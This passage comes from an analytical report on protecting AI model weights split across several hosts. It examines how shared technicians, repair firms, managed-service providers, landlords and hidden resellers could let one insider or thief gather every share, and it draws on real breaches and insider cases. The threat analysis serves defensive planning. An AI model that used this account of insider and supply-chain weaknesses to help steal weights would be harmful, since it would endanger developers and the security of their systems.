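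Bloomberg's information came largely from Resecurity, a security company that said it had infiltrated the hacking group. According to The Columbian's version of the story, the hack affected about 2,000 customers, and the hackers logged in to the accounts of at least five. Computing's *Data centre hacks affect Apple, Microsoft and more* identifies these five as China's main foreign exchange trading platform and four Indian firms, including India's National Internet Exchange. Resecurity's *Cyber Attacks on Data Center Organizations* counts records instead of customers, with more than 2,000 from one operator and another 1,210 from an operator based in Singapore.

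Resecurity first warned the operators in September 2021. Both operators forced customers to change their passwords in January 2023, when the hackers still had the data. The hackers then offered it for sale, for $175,000 according to Computing. GDS acknowledged a breach of its support website in 2021. STT GDC said it had found no unauthorised access or data loss, and that the logins were old and no longer valid.

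The companies disagreed with Resecurity about what the logins could be used for. GDS said in a statement to Bloomberg, reproduced by Data Center Dynamics, that customers used the website for minor things such as service tickets, equipment deliveries and maintenance reports, and that requests "typically require offline follow up and confirmation". STT GDC (2023) said in a statement on the day of the report that a threat to its portals had "no bearing whatsoever on the physical security" of its data centres. The portals ran on other companies' cloud systems and had no connection to the buildings' infrastructure or to customers' machines.

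Resecurity, however, reported that the portals it observed in January 2023 had functions for remote hands, for access permissions and for moving equipment in and out, and that one of the hackers had been checking which customers could use remote hands. Computing likewise reported that the support websites controlled physical access to the equipment. The scenario was "a nightmare waiting to happen", according to Michael Henry, a former chief information officer of the American operator Digital Realty.

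STT GDC's statement mostly addresses whether someone could get from the portal into a customer's servers over the network. A work order needs no such connection, because a person carries it out at the server. The important question is whether staff confirm the order by some other route before acting on it. GDS claimed that its staff typically did. STT GDC described no such check, although it may have had one.

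Other operators' documents make Resecurity's description of the portals plausible. At Equinix and Cologix, customers manage physical access and order technicians through the portal. EdgeConneX lets customers authorise and remove visitors by ticket, and the administrator of an Iron Mountain account can change the access list and submit remote-hands requests. These documents are weak evidence about GDS and STT GDC, and Resecurity had security services to sell. Still, STT GDC's blanket denial is hard to accept without knowing how its staff verified requests. None of the reports on the stolen logins describes anybody using them to enter a building or touch a server, and several customers, including Amazon Web Services, said that their systems were unaffected.

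The hackers also compromised a mailbox that one operator used to register visitors and extracted a list of surveillance cameras, both of which could help someone avoid notice. Data Center Dynamics reported that there were about 30,000 cameras, many with passwords as simple as "admin". Resecurity thought the hackers could have used the cameras to watch customers' equipment, but said the operators never responded on this point.

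The list of customers is the most relevant part for split weights. It included Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, which all sell competing cloud services. The argument that rival clouds will not pool their shares does not cover a thief who finds both clouds' logins in a data-centre operator's customer database. The two operators were not entirely separate either, since STT GDC owned a minority stake in GDS, though it described GDS as independently operated. In one of Resecurity's cases, an American data-centre company was a customer of one of the affected operators, and its IT staff's logins opened the customer portal at another data centre.

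Tencent told Bloomberg that it managed its servers directly and that the operators had no access to the data on them. This arrangement is probably a tenant's best defence. If the tenant keeps its disk keys elsewhere and refuses console sessions it didn't arrange, a false work order can cause an outage or the loss of a disk without giving anyone a usable share.

### Running two hosts in one building

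Storing shares in distant buildings with different landlords would avoid most of this. But distance slows computation, because the protocol makes the hosts wait for each other at every layer of multiplications. The table below assumes that producing one word of output takes 1,000 successive exchanges, a round number for illustration. The first delay is roughly what Liu and colleagues measured between two directly connected servers. The next two add the time a signal takes to travel through fibre, which they estimate at about a microsecond per 200 metres. The last is a typical long-distance delay.

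| Where the two servers are | Delay per exchange | Waiting time per word |
|---|---|---|
| Same room | 2 microseconds | 0.002 seconds |
| Buildings 200 metres apart | 4 microseconds | 0.004 seconds |
| Opposite sides of a city, 10 km apart | about 100 microseconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Distant cities | 50 milliseconds | 50 seconds |

Users won't wait 50 seconds for a word, so a developer that wants to serve a model this way has to put the hosts close together. Network capacity isn't the main constraint. After Liu and colleagues rewrote their secret-sharing program for a fast local network, it used only about 5 of the 200 gigabits per second available. At first the faster hardware had made the program slower, because they had configured the software for bulk transfers and the protocol needed many small, quick exchanges.

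Liu and colleagues estimate a thousandfold speed-up by multiplying three factors of about ten. Earlier researchers measured the first by moving from wide-area to local networks. Liu and colleagues got the second from their own rewrite. They expect the third from more processor cores and better-matched machines, but haven't demonstrated it. The delays in the table are enough to support the case for proximity, even if not all three factors hold.

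The simplest way to get this speed would be to put both servers in one cloud provider's data centre. Liu and colleagues reject this because a single employee could reach both servers. They add that parties who trust one provider that much don't need MPC, because the provider could run the whole computation for them.

Their first alternative is for two large cloud companies to build neighbouring data centres, with separate staff, on the same city block. A 150-metre cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs about $500, which is cheap compared with the servers. The companies could rent the arrangement to banks, hospitals or anyone else with data to split. Liu and colleagues knew of no such service in 2025. They also concede that neighbouring buildings are usually under the same government, which matters if one party distrusts it, and suggest putting the two data centres on opposite sides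 of a national border in those cases.

The second alternative needs no new buildings. Each party puts its own server in the same colocation building and connects the two with a private cable. Unlike a cloud company, the operator doesn't control the software on the machines, but it has physical access to both, so a single technician could reach both servers. Liu and colleagues propose tamper-proof cages. Sensors would detect a break-in, and the server would then erase its memory, lose power or, in the most drastic version, physically destroy itself. Each party could also post an employee beside its server or hire a guard company it trusts. Liu and colleagues leave the design of the cages to future work and don't recommend one approach over the others.

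Such a cage would work badly with remote hands. If opening it erases the share, somebody has to reload the share after every routine repair, and the people who load shares are the ones most likely to have access to all of them. A cage that doesn't erase the share during authorised repairs avoids this, but it also doesn't stop the authorised technician. Guards would have physical access too, so a guard company that works for both tenants would need its own row in the access table. Stationing one employee from each host beside each server looks more robust, but it means paying people to sit in a machine room day and night.

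In the table, moving the second server to a building 200 metres away adds only 0.002 seconds per word, so nearly all of the gain in speed comes from being in the same neighbourhood, not the same building. Two colocation operators on the same street could therefore give a developer most of the speed without a common technician, provided that they share no staff, guards or repair firms. Even a server on the far side of the city might be tolerable for some uses, at about ten words a second before adding calculation time.

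### Neighbouring tenants

Other customers of the building can get close to a server too. This is the main concern of Shah and Feldman (2026), who warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that an American company could be training its best models a rack away from a Chinese tenant subject to Beijing's intelligence laws. Shah is a former national security official at the US Department of Commerce, and Feldman was a law student who had worked as an AI engineer for the federal government. They argue that a tenant or technician with regular access could get past key cards and cameras, plant a device nearby or swap a component for an altered one. They think the risk is growing because American and Chinese companies are competing for scarce space in the same South-East Asian markets, and landlords rarely disclose who else is in the building.

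They write that colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, but name no source for either figure. Both figures could be right if most colocation sites are small, but they measure how common shared buildings are in general and are little evidence of where frontier weights are kept.

Shah and Feldman also offer no case in which a tenant stole something from the server next door. Their opening example, a Chinese-owned facility in Wyoming that American officials shut down in 2024, caused concern because it was near a nuclear missile base. The argument is stronger for technicians than for tenants, because technicians open other people's cages as part of their job, while a neighbouring tenant would have to defeat a lock it has no reason to touch. Still, under Equinix's *Visiting an IBX*, a tenant's badge holder with guest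 privileges can sign in up to five guests at a time, who must show identification and stay with their host. In a room of single cabinets, those guests could walk down the same aisle as the servers that hold a share, past the cameras, though a private cage would keep them further away.

A hostile tenant beside host A is near only one share. The danger is greater if host B rents in the same building, as the proposal for a private cable between two colocated servers would require. The tenant could then target both hosts from one rented space, and might also get to know the technicians who serve all three customers.

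Shah and Feldman recommend that companies with frontier systems find out who their neighbours are, and that regulators set minimum standards for building access, staff screening and checks on incoming hardware. Staff screening and hardware checks would also help against technicians. A US rule of January 2025 restricted where companies could store model weights and required them to keep the weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. A developer that wants such protections now has to get them by contract from its hosts, which in turn have to get them from their landlords.

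## Maintenance firms and outside engineers who serve several hosts

Hosts in separate buildings with separate landlords can still hire the same outside firm. For example, the vendor engineer in the access table repairs equipment at both B and C. She doesn't work for either host or either landlord, so a developer that collects staff lists from all four companies won't find her name.

There may be many people like her. Shah and Feldman write that data centres swap servers constantly and that short-term local contractors often do this work, though they give no figures. If so, an access table will get long quickly, because it should include even people who worked there for only a week.

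### What each job can reach

The table below lists the main kinds of outside worker in an AI data centre. "Directly" means the access that comes with the job is enough to get a readable copy of a share. "Further steps" means the worker would need something else as well, such as a disk key or an accomplice. The entries are judgements based on what the jobs involve, and an individual contract may allow more or less access.

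| Outside worker | Access the job needs | What that access reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities-management staff | Power, cooling and fire systems, sometimes inside cages | Usually availability alone |
| Server or chip vendor's field engineer | The open server and its parts, sometimes a console | A share directly if the disk is unencrypted, otherwise with further steps |
| Independent repair firm | The same, plus failed parts to take away | The same |
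| Cabling crew | The backs of racks and the routes between cages | Availability, and a share only with further steps |
| Guard | Doors, keys and cameras | A share only with further steps |
| Staffing-agency worker | Whatever the post requires | Depends entirely on the post |
| Remote managed-service provider | Administrator logins, with no need to enter the building | A share directly, unless an enclave protects it |

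Facilities staff could shut down a host, and with additive shares, stopping one host stops the model. They may also get physical access to the servers. Many AI servers now use liquid cooling, which brings coolant right up to the chips, so a mechanic fixing a leak may be working inside an open rack.

Vendors' field engineers are probably the most worrying of the workers with physical access. They know the equipment and open it as part of the job. They also bring in new parts, which could conceal the kind of monitoring device that Liu and colleagues warn about. Few companies make AI chips, so two hosts are likely to share a vendor however carefully the developer chose them. An independent repair firm can service several makers' machines, so it could work for both hosts even if they had bought different servers.

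A cabling crew could tap the line between two hosts, but the traffic should be encrypted. Even without encryption, the crew would see mostly the masked differences from the multiplication protocol, which reveal nothing about the weights. The delivery of the shares is more sensitive, because if the dealer sends both shares over the same line, only encryption keeps someone tapping that line from reading the model.

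Guards have no login, but they can let in someone who knows what to do with a server. If one guard company covers all three hosts' buildings and rotates its staff between them, one guard and one skilled outsider could do what would otherwise take an insider at each host.

Unlike the others, remote administrators can largely get around disk encryption, because a running server decrypts its own disk for anyone logged in with enough rights. An administrator could also work on A and B on the same day without a badge, a building access ticket or an entry in a cage log.

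### A firm in common and a person in common

A maintenance firm that names several cloud companies as customers is a possible link between them. The customer list doesn't show whether the same engineers visit more than one company's sites, whether they enter the cages or only service the generators outside, or whether the firm subcontracts the work.

Two hosts in the same city can share far more engineers than they would if the repair firm assigned staff at random from across the country. Suppose the firm has 400 engineers nationwide, and over a year 20 of them visit host A and 20 visit host B. If the firm chose them at random, the expected number who visited both would be 20 × 20 / 400 = 1, with about a 35 percent chance that nobody did. In practice a firm presumably sends whoever lives nearby. If both hosts are in one city and the firm has 40 engineers there, the expected number who visit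 both is 20 × 20 / 40 = 10.

If a model is split between just these two hosts, with the staff numbers and recruitment rate used earlier, having ten people who serve both raises the yearly chance of losing both shares from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. The firm's customer list does not show how many people serve both hosts. The overlap is likely to be greatest between hosts that compute on shares together, since they have to be close to each other for speed.

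A developer could ask the firm to assign separate crews to A and B. This removes the shared engineer, but somebody at the firm still schedules both crews, and the firm's computers may hold logins, keys or door codes for both hosts.

### Logins that open many clients' systems

In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, over a hacking campaign that Dark Reading's *APT10 Indictments Show Expansion of MSP Targeting, Cloud Hopper Campaign* links to the name Cloud Hopper. The campaign targeted managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' computers remotely. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, the men belonged to a group called APT10 and acted in association with a regional bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. Prosecutors allege that from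 about 2014 the group broke into service providers to reach their clients.

The group allegedly stole administrators' credentials from the providers and used them to enter the clients' networks. One provider with offices in New York had clients in 11 fields who were affected, including banking, biotechnology and mining. The whole campaign had victims in at least 12 countries. Prosecutors also allege that the group moved one client's stolen data onto computers belonging to the provider or its other clients before taking it away. A provider's network could therefore connect companies that may never have dealt with one another.

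These remain allegations, and the Justice Department notes that the defendants are presumed innocent. If they are accurate, the attackers did not need anyone at the providers to be disloyal. An administrator's row in the access table therefore also covers anyone who steals that administrator's login, which vetting the administrator would not prevent. The annual chance of a break-in at a provider is presumably much higher than the 1 in 10,000 assumed for recruiting one person.

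The largest cloud companies probably administer their own servers, so smaller hosts that rent out GPUs seem more likely to share a managed-service provider. A developer that wants three or four independent hosts may well have to include some of these smaller hosts.

At Opexus, a Washington contractor, employees misused the logins. Opexus supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them, so it linked agencies that otherwise kept their own systems. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, which doesn't name the company, describes what two of its employees, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, did with that access. On 1 February 2025 Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and gave it to Muneeb. Someone then used it to get into that person's email.

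Opexus fired both men by video call on 18 February after discovering Sohaib's earlier felony conviction. Nothing in the Justice Department's account suggests that the company had noticed the password lookup 17 days before. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that the company locked Sohaib out during the call but forgot about Muneeb, who was working on the databases within six minutes. About 96 of them had been deleted within hours. According to Sims, Muneeb also took 1,805 files from the Commission and federal tax information on more than 450 people. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that some agencies permanently lost all the public-records requests they received between 14 and 18 February.

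In May 2026, a jury convicted Sohaib of password trafficking, a firearms offence and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. Muneeb had pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, which lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026. Sims reports that Muneeb has since tried to withdraw his plea.

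A contractor might delete shares rather than steal them, and the damage would depend on the sharing scheme. With additive shares, wiping host A's share stops the model until the owner, who presumably keeps the full weights, splits them again. With a two-of-three threshold, the model survives the loss of A's share, but a contractor who serves both A and B can stop it by wiping both of their shares. To recover, the owner's deployment engineers then have to handle every share again.

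The password lookup is closer to a theft of weights, because copying a record leaves nothing missing for anyone to notice. The lookup also took two people who trusted each other completely. Twins who worked one at each of two hosts would count as two people in the table, but recruiting one might be nearly enough to get both.

Screening should have caught the brothers, since both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. According to Sims, those crimes included a conspiracy to covertly install hardware at the State Department to keep monitoring its systems. Opexus said it had run extensive background checks before hiring them. A model developer would be in a weaker position than the agencies were, because it has no contract with the firms its hosts hire and would have to trust each host to ask how those firms screen their staff.

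### Supervisors who could not judge the work

A host can have a vetted supervisor watch an outside engineer work, instead of vetting the engineer. Microsoft did this for about ten years on US Defense Department systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive cloud data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, but many of the engineers who understood Microsoft's cloud worked abroad, including in China.

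In 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, described how the company got around this. An engineer in China filed a repair ticket, which was picked up by a "digital escort", an American with a security clearance. They met on a video call, where the engineer sent commands and the escort entered them into the government's system. The data was not classified, but some of it directly supported military operations.

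The escorts mostly came from outside firms. Microsoft first used contacts at Lockheed Martin to hire them and later turned to staffing companies. ProPublica identified two of these, Insight Global and ASM Research. An Insight Global advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a clearance, but listed specific technical skills only as "highly preferred" and "nice to have". One Insight Global escort said the company's team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's China-based engineers and developers. Federal guidance for maintenance on government premises requires escorts to be "technically qualified" as well as cleared. Insight Global told ProPublica that it checks candidates' technical ability and trains them.

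A dishonest engineer could misuse this arrangement without a dishonest escort, even though it resembles a two-person rule in that the engineer has no access and the escort acts only on instructions. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that an escort would have "no idea" if a harmlessly named script did something malicious. An access table would list "no" in every column for such an engineer because she never logs in to anything, although she could be the most dangerous person it fails to flag.

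Microsoft replied that its global staff "have no direct access to customer data or customer systems", that escorts receive specific training, and that an internal review called Lockbox checks whether requests are safe. A Microsoft employee in the US takes part in that review. If the reviewer understands the commands, they might be the competent second person that the escort wasn't, but the company declined to give details. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the system, pointed to audit logs and called the remaining risk minimal. Erickson said that escorts would end a session and file a report if they suspected something, and described the benefit as "a recording and a witness". He thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

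A recording is more useful against sabotage than against theft, because the owner can use it to find the command that broke something and repair the damage. It may also identify an engineer who copied a share, but only after the share has leaked.

There is no public evidence that anyone abused the arrangement. ProPublica says it is difficult to know whether an escorted engineer ever carried out an attack.

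The customer also seems to have known very little about it. A former chief information officer of the department told ProPublica that he probably should have known, and a spokesperson for its IT agency had trouble finding anyone who knew about it. Microsoft says it disclosed the escorts in its authorisation documents, but a security plan it gave the department, which ProPublica later obtained, did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. If the Pentagon could miss this in a supplier it had formally authorised, an AI company could easily miss something similar at a host.

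Cost explains much of the design. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who negotiated with federal officials, said the officials had raised the idea of hiring American citizens to maintain the cloud directly. He thought this would make the move to the cloud too expensive, and called escorts "the path of least resistance". A developer that asks its hosts for vetted administrators at the lowest price might get the same arrangement, in which a vetted person types what an unvetted one dictates.

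Staffing agencies can also link hosts. Suppose a team of 50 escorts, the size of Insight Global's, worked for all three hosts of a split model, with each member able to reach every share. At the recruitment rate used earlier, the chance that a state recruits at least one of them in a year is about 1 in 200, compared with 1 in a million for three hosts with separate staff. Nobody outside the companies can say whether rival clouds use the same team. When ProPublica asked whether other federal cloud providers used escorts, Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record and Oracle did not respond.

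ProPublica reported that the Pentagon sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" and opened an investigation into whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. It also reported that in September 2025 the Pentagon banned suppliers from using China-based personnel on its systems and required a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers. The ban removes the staff who worried officials most, but it doesn't by itself enable escorts to understand engineers' commands.

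### Contractors that rival AI companies have in common

AI companies that keep their training methods secret from one another hire some of the same contractors. One is Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to help train models. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers, and Meta was one until this spring. On 30 March 2026 a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. According to *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* (Kannegieter), the data allegedly included source code, experts' personal details and video interviews with them, and the asking price for non-exclusive use was $1 million.

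Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*, citing WIRED, says that Meta paused all work with Mercor indefinitely and that other major AI companies were reconsidering theirs. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic. The worry was that the data might show how Mercor's customers build their models. Kannegieter says it is unclear how much of this data leaked, as opposed to information about the experts. Mercor did not comment on whether anyone had accessed customers' data.

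The Mercor breach is only an analogy, because Mercor did not host weights, but it is a good test of the argument from commercial rivalry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had strong reasons to keep their methods from one another, but all three had hired Mercor, so a breach there gave a thief a chance to steal from all of them.

Mint also reports that the breach was linked to an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source tool that millions of developers use to connect their applications to AI services. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. LiteLLM was in effect a fourth party, a supplier of the AI companies' supplier. If the repair firms of hosts A and B relied on the same compromised tool, an attacker might get into both firms even if they shared no employees. An access table that lists only people would omit that tool.

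After such a breach, a developer with split weights could suspend the contract and immediately refresh all the shares, without waiting to learn what the thief had taken. This would come too late if the thief already had enough shares to reconstruct the weights.

Liu and colleagues expect reputational damage to keep a large cloud company honest. Mercor's experience suggests that a contractor may suffer less of this damage. Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach, but Dina reports that by July it was in early talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation the previous October. This is weak evidence, because Mercor was a victim rather than a conspirator and the talks may come to nothing. Still, fear of losing a customer may not be enough to make a contractor protect several hosts' secrets.

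Firms that test AI models can also be a common link. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, connects incidents at those three companies to one evaluation contractor, Irregular.

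## Rented buildings and resold GPU capacity with one operator underneath

Two hosts may not know that the same third company runs the machines for both of them, even though they usually know which maintenance firms they have hired. The company that bills for a rented GPU often doesn't own the building, and it may not own or run the servers either.

### The layers beneath a rented GPU

Cipher Digital is an American bitcoin miner that is becoming a data-centre landlord. In September 2025, it leased a building it owns in Colorado City, Texas, to Fluidstack, a British AI computing company (Weiss, 2025). Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $3 Billion in Contracted Revenue* (2025) reports that the lease gives Fluidstack a dedicated space for GPUs and that Google guarantees $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations. Cipher's chief executive says that tenants build out the space themselves. He insists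 that Cipher is not a "neocloud", the industry's word for a company that gives customers direct access to chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *CIFR Stock Drops After Q3 Revenue Miss*.

So at least four companies, counting the customer, are involved when somebody rents a GPU in that building from Fluidstack. The table below lists the usual layers. The entries are judgements about typical arrangements, and one company often fills several rows.

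| Layer | Physical access | Administrative access |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power owner | Grounds and electrical equipment | None |
| Building owner | Machine halls, and cages if the lease allows it | Doors and cameras, but not servers |
| Server owner | Only if its own staff do repairs | None from ownership alone |
| Cluster operator | Usually, through its own or hired technicians | Firmware, operating systems and networks |
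| Reseller | Usually none | Anything from billing records to administrator accounts |
| Customer | None | Its own software and data |

The cluster operator, which makes a group of servers work as one computer, has by far the widest access, because whoever sets up the servers controls the software underneath everything the customer later installs. According to *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a survey of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, an operator that has replaced the cabling inside one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks then loads matching firmware onto every component, installs the operating system on all the servers, connects them to the wider network and runs test jobs. This takes between nine hours and several days.

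Some operators keep control of the machine while a customer is using it. Nebius, a large GPU cloud, gives customers virtual machines that run on an internal cluster, so Nebius administers a layer below them. CoreWeave and Oracle rent out whole physical servers, so they have no hypervisor through which to read the customer's memory, but they still supply the firmware and take the servers back for repairs.

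A shared landlord poses less risk than shared administrators. Suppose ten of a landlord's staff can enter the machine halls of both hosts, and each has the 1 in 10 chance used earlier of getting a usable share out of a server. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being recruited in a given year, the yearly chance of losing both shares through them is about 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000 if anyone who can extract one share can extract the other. For ten administrators who can read both shares, the chance is 1 in 1,000 at the same recruitment rate. Enclaves could narrow or even reverse this gap, because their designers mainly wanted to shut out administrators.

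Builders also have physical access, but only before the shares arrive, so they can't copy one. MarketBeat reports that more than 400 people were on site at Barber Lake, Cipher's Colorado City campus, on a typical workday early in 2026. An intelligence service might still use one of them to hide a device, and a host's access list wouldn't include that person.

### Companies that share a landlord, machines or software

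Cipher Digital (2026) reported two 300-megawatt leases in February 2026, a 15-year lease with AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and a 10-year lease with Fluidstack and Google. A developer could easily treat AWS and Fluidstack as independent hosts. The table lists this case with two weaker or vaguer ones from SemiAnalysis.

| Date | Company underneath | Companies on top | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|
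| February 2026 | Cipher Digital | AWS; Fluidstack, with Google | A landlord, at separate sites |
| November 2025 | Oracle, CoreWeave or AWS | Several smaller GPU clouds, which Nanos and colleagues don't name | Apparently machines; sites unknown |
| November 2025 | Nebius | Voltage Park and Gcore | Open-source cluster software |

The AWS lease is at Cipher's Black Pearl site, according to MarketBeat, and Fluidstack's is at Barber Lake, so the technicians on shift at the two sites are probably different people. The sites may have the same head office, including whoever manages the badge system, hires the guard company or sends engineers to visit. AWS also has many other data centres, so a share placed with AWS may be far from any Cipher building.

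Nebius's row is the least worrying. Voltage Park and Gcore schedule customers' jobs with Soperator, a program that Nebius wrote and published, but this doesn't give Nebius's staff a login at either company. A hidden flaw in Soperator could affect all three companies, as could a flaw in Linux.

Some of the same companies also have financial ties. Google received 5.4 percent of Cipher in return for guaranteeing Fluidstack's lease, so it owns part of its rival Amazon's landlord. A stake that size doesn't give Google access to the buildings, but it does make the rival clouds less separate than the argument from commercial rivalry assumes.

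These arrangements also change quickly. When S&P Global (2025) described the two deals in November 2025, the Fluidstack lease was for 168 megawatts. The Energy Mag's *Cipher Mining Rebrands as Cipher Digital* (2026) carries a March 2026 headline about a third data-centre lease. By Cipher's third-quarter results, a revised agreement with an unnamed "top AI lab" had extended the Barber Lake term from 10 years to 20. A developer that checked its hosts' landlords in February would have needed to check again by autumn.

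### Subleases and white-label hosting

In a sublease, a tenant rents out some of its space to another company, which brings its own servers. The subtenant deals with the main tenant instead of the landlord, and the main tenant may keep keys to the server cage. The landlord's records might show only the main tenant's name. Two hosts could therefore sublet from different tenants in the same building without either appearing on the landlord's customer list.

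In white-label hosting, one company runs the machines and another sells them under its own name, with its own website, prices and contract. The seller may only handle billing, or it may also hold administrator accounts so that it can help customers. If it holds those accounts, its staff can reach the share, along with everyone who already could.

Nanos and colleagues looked for resale in their survey, which tracked 209 GPU clouds and rated 84. They ran a whois lookup, which returns the registered holder of an internet address, on the machines they rented. In "numerous tests of smaller providers", the holder was Oracle, CoreWeave or AWS. They published no count, so the survey doesn't show what fraction of clouds resell. Resale is at least common enough that SemiAnalysis' *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* lists brokers, platforms and aggregators as one of the market's four main categories.

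The whois test can be wrong in both directions. A cloud might own its servers and rent only the addresses, or resell somebody else's servers under its own addresses. The test also doesn't show who owns the building. Still, it takes almost no effort, and a developer that skipped it could miss the most obvious cases.

Running a cluster takes skills that new companies may lack. Some cloud providers in the survey first tried to install Slurm, the usual program for scheduling jobs, about a week before handing a cluster over for testing. Such a company has an obvious reason to rent a finished cluster and sell it under its own name.

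The developer may also welcome an intermediary, because working with separate organisations is slow. In *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) surveyed systems that split trust between several parties. Meta said it initially took months to add each new advertiser to its multi-party computation. Some blockchain projects avoided such delays by buying ready-made nodes from companies such as Blockdaemon. The nodes were supposed to be independent, but a break-in at one supplier could compromise a significant fraction of them. Dauterman and colleagues also warn that using different clouds doesn't help if one party administers the machines on all of them.

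### Two brands on one cluster

Suppose a developer splits a model additively between two GPU clouds, A in Britain and B in Singapore. The clouds have different owners and staff, and neither knows who supplies the other. Both rent their servers from the same operator, O, so the two shares end up on O's cluster, possibly in the same rack.

At the recruitment rate used earlier, the yearly chance of losing both shares would be about 1 in 10,000 if A and B each ran their own machines with 100 people. It rises to just under 1 in 100 if the same 100 people at O can read both shares, because one person can then steal the model, where it would otherwise take two. A and B could still truthfully tell the developer that they have no employees in common.

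An administrator at O would still have to realise that the two shares belong together. O's network records would make this easy, because they would show one customer of A and one customer of B constantly exchanging data.

O's other customers also become a risk. Shah and Feldman note that flaws in virtualisation software, GPUs and management systems sometimes let one tenant see into another's environment. An outsider would have to find a way into each cluster if the shares were held on separate ones, but a single flaw in O's cluster might expose both shares.

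The developer might notice that its model ran suspiciously fast. Signals travel 200 metres of fibre per microsecond, so a 5-microsecond round trip means the servers are at most 500 metres of cable apart. If A and B were 50 kilometres apart, as they claimed, every round trip would take at least 500 microseconds. O could add a delay to make the servers look further apart. The timing test can expose a shared building but not a company that runs two clusters in two cities, and it is useless if the developer asked for neighbouring sites.

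The damage from hidden resale depends on the sharing scheme. Suppose a developer picks hosts at random from 12 clouds, where one operator runs four of them, another runs two, and the remaining six run their own machines. With two additive shares, the chance that one operator gets both is about 11 percent. With three additive shares, the chance that one operator gets all of them is under 2 percent. With a two-of-three threshold, the chance that one operator can rebuild the model rises to 28 percent, because it needs only two of the three shares. These proportions are invented, and nobody should pick hosts at random, but a developer that prefers threshold sharing for its reliability has more reason to check who runs the machines.

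### VPN apps with hidden common owners

A VPN app sends a person's internet traffic through the provider's servers, so users have to trust whoever runs them. One company can own many VPN brands. Open Technology Fund's *Linking Suspicious and Insecure Apps in the VPN Ecosystem* (2025) cites a 2019 count of 105 VPNs run by 24 companies. Some owners disclose their brands, as Kape Technologies does on its website with ExpressVPN and Private Internet Access.

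In *Hidden Links*, Mixon-Baca, Knockel and Crandall (2025) looked for VPN providers with undisclosed common owners. They started with the 100 most downloaded VPN apps, dropped those from American providers, and picked out 13 providers that seemed related or deceptive. Ten of the 13 fell into three families, whose apps had more than 700 million downloads on Google Play.

Files inside the apps were the most useful source, since some listed the names of sister apps from supposedly unrelated companies. Business filings also helped, showing addresses in China for ten providers that supposedly operated from Singapore. Domain registrations were little help because every provider had hidden its details, and social media revealed nothing useful.

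The most convincing evidence came from passwords that the developers had left in the apps. In one family, the researchers used the credentials from one provider's app to connect to the servers of the other two. Mixon-Baca and colleagues treat this as much stronger evidence than similar code, because two honest companies might unknowingly hire the same programmer, or one might copy the other's code.

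They were puzzled that the owners had set up separate companies but kept the same code, passwords and servers. Their simplest explanation is cost, since one team can then run everything. If that is right, an operator behind two GPU brands would probably also keep the companies separate but share the technical systems, so a developer should look for traces in those systems. However, the study would have missed an owner that had paid to separate both, so the three providers that fitted no family may be independent or just better hidden.

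### WoSign and StartCom

WoSign, a Chinese company, and StartCom, an Israeli one, were certificate authorities, which issue the digital certificates that let a browser check that it has reached the genuine website. On about 1 November 2015, WoSign took full ownership of StartCom through companies in Britain and Hong Kong. *WoSign and StartCom*, a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, describes traces in the certificates showing that more than the ownership had changed.

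WoSign's certificates carried long random serial numbers. Written in hexadecimal, which has 16 digits, the recent ones always began with a digit from 1 to 6. From 18 December 2015, when StartCom's website closed for an upgrade, StartCom's certificates followed the same pattern. An ordinary random number of that length can begin with any digit except 0, so it fits the pattern 40 percent of the time. The chance of twenty in a row fitting by luck is about 1 in 90 million.

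With the switch, StartCom also began naming its intermediate certificates the way WoSign did. The days when it issued fewer certificates moved from Friday and Saturday, the weekend in Israel, to Saturday and Sunday. During the closure, it issued three certificates for the personal blog of WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang. The following July, a researcher experimenting with a StartCom tool got it to produce two WoSign certificates.

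Mozilla concluded that StartCom was using either WoSign's infrastructure or a clone of it. The difference would matter a great deal for a pair of hosts, because a clone with its own administrators is still a second host running the same software, while hosts that share a single system are separate only by contract. Google (2016) concluded that StartCom had replaced its infrastructure, staff, policies and issuance systems with WoSign's, which is the worse of the two cases.

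Mozilla traced the ownership through public company registers in Israel, Britain and Hong Kong, some of which charge for documents. Wang was a director of every company in the chain. Yet in February 2016, when Mozilla asked about its rule that such companies must report a change of control, he wrote that there had been none. In September he was still describing "two independent company". When a former StartCom employee tried to draw attention to the matter, StartCom threatened legal action.

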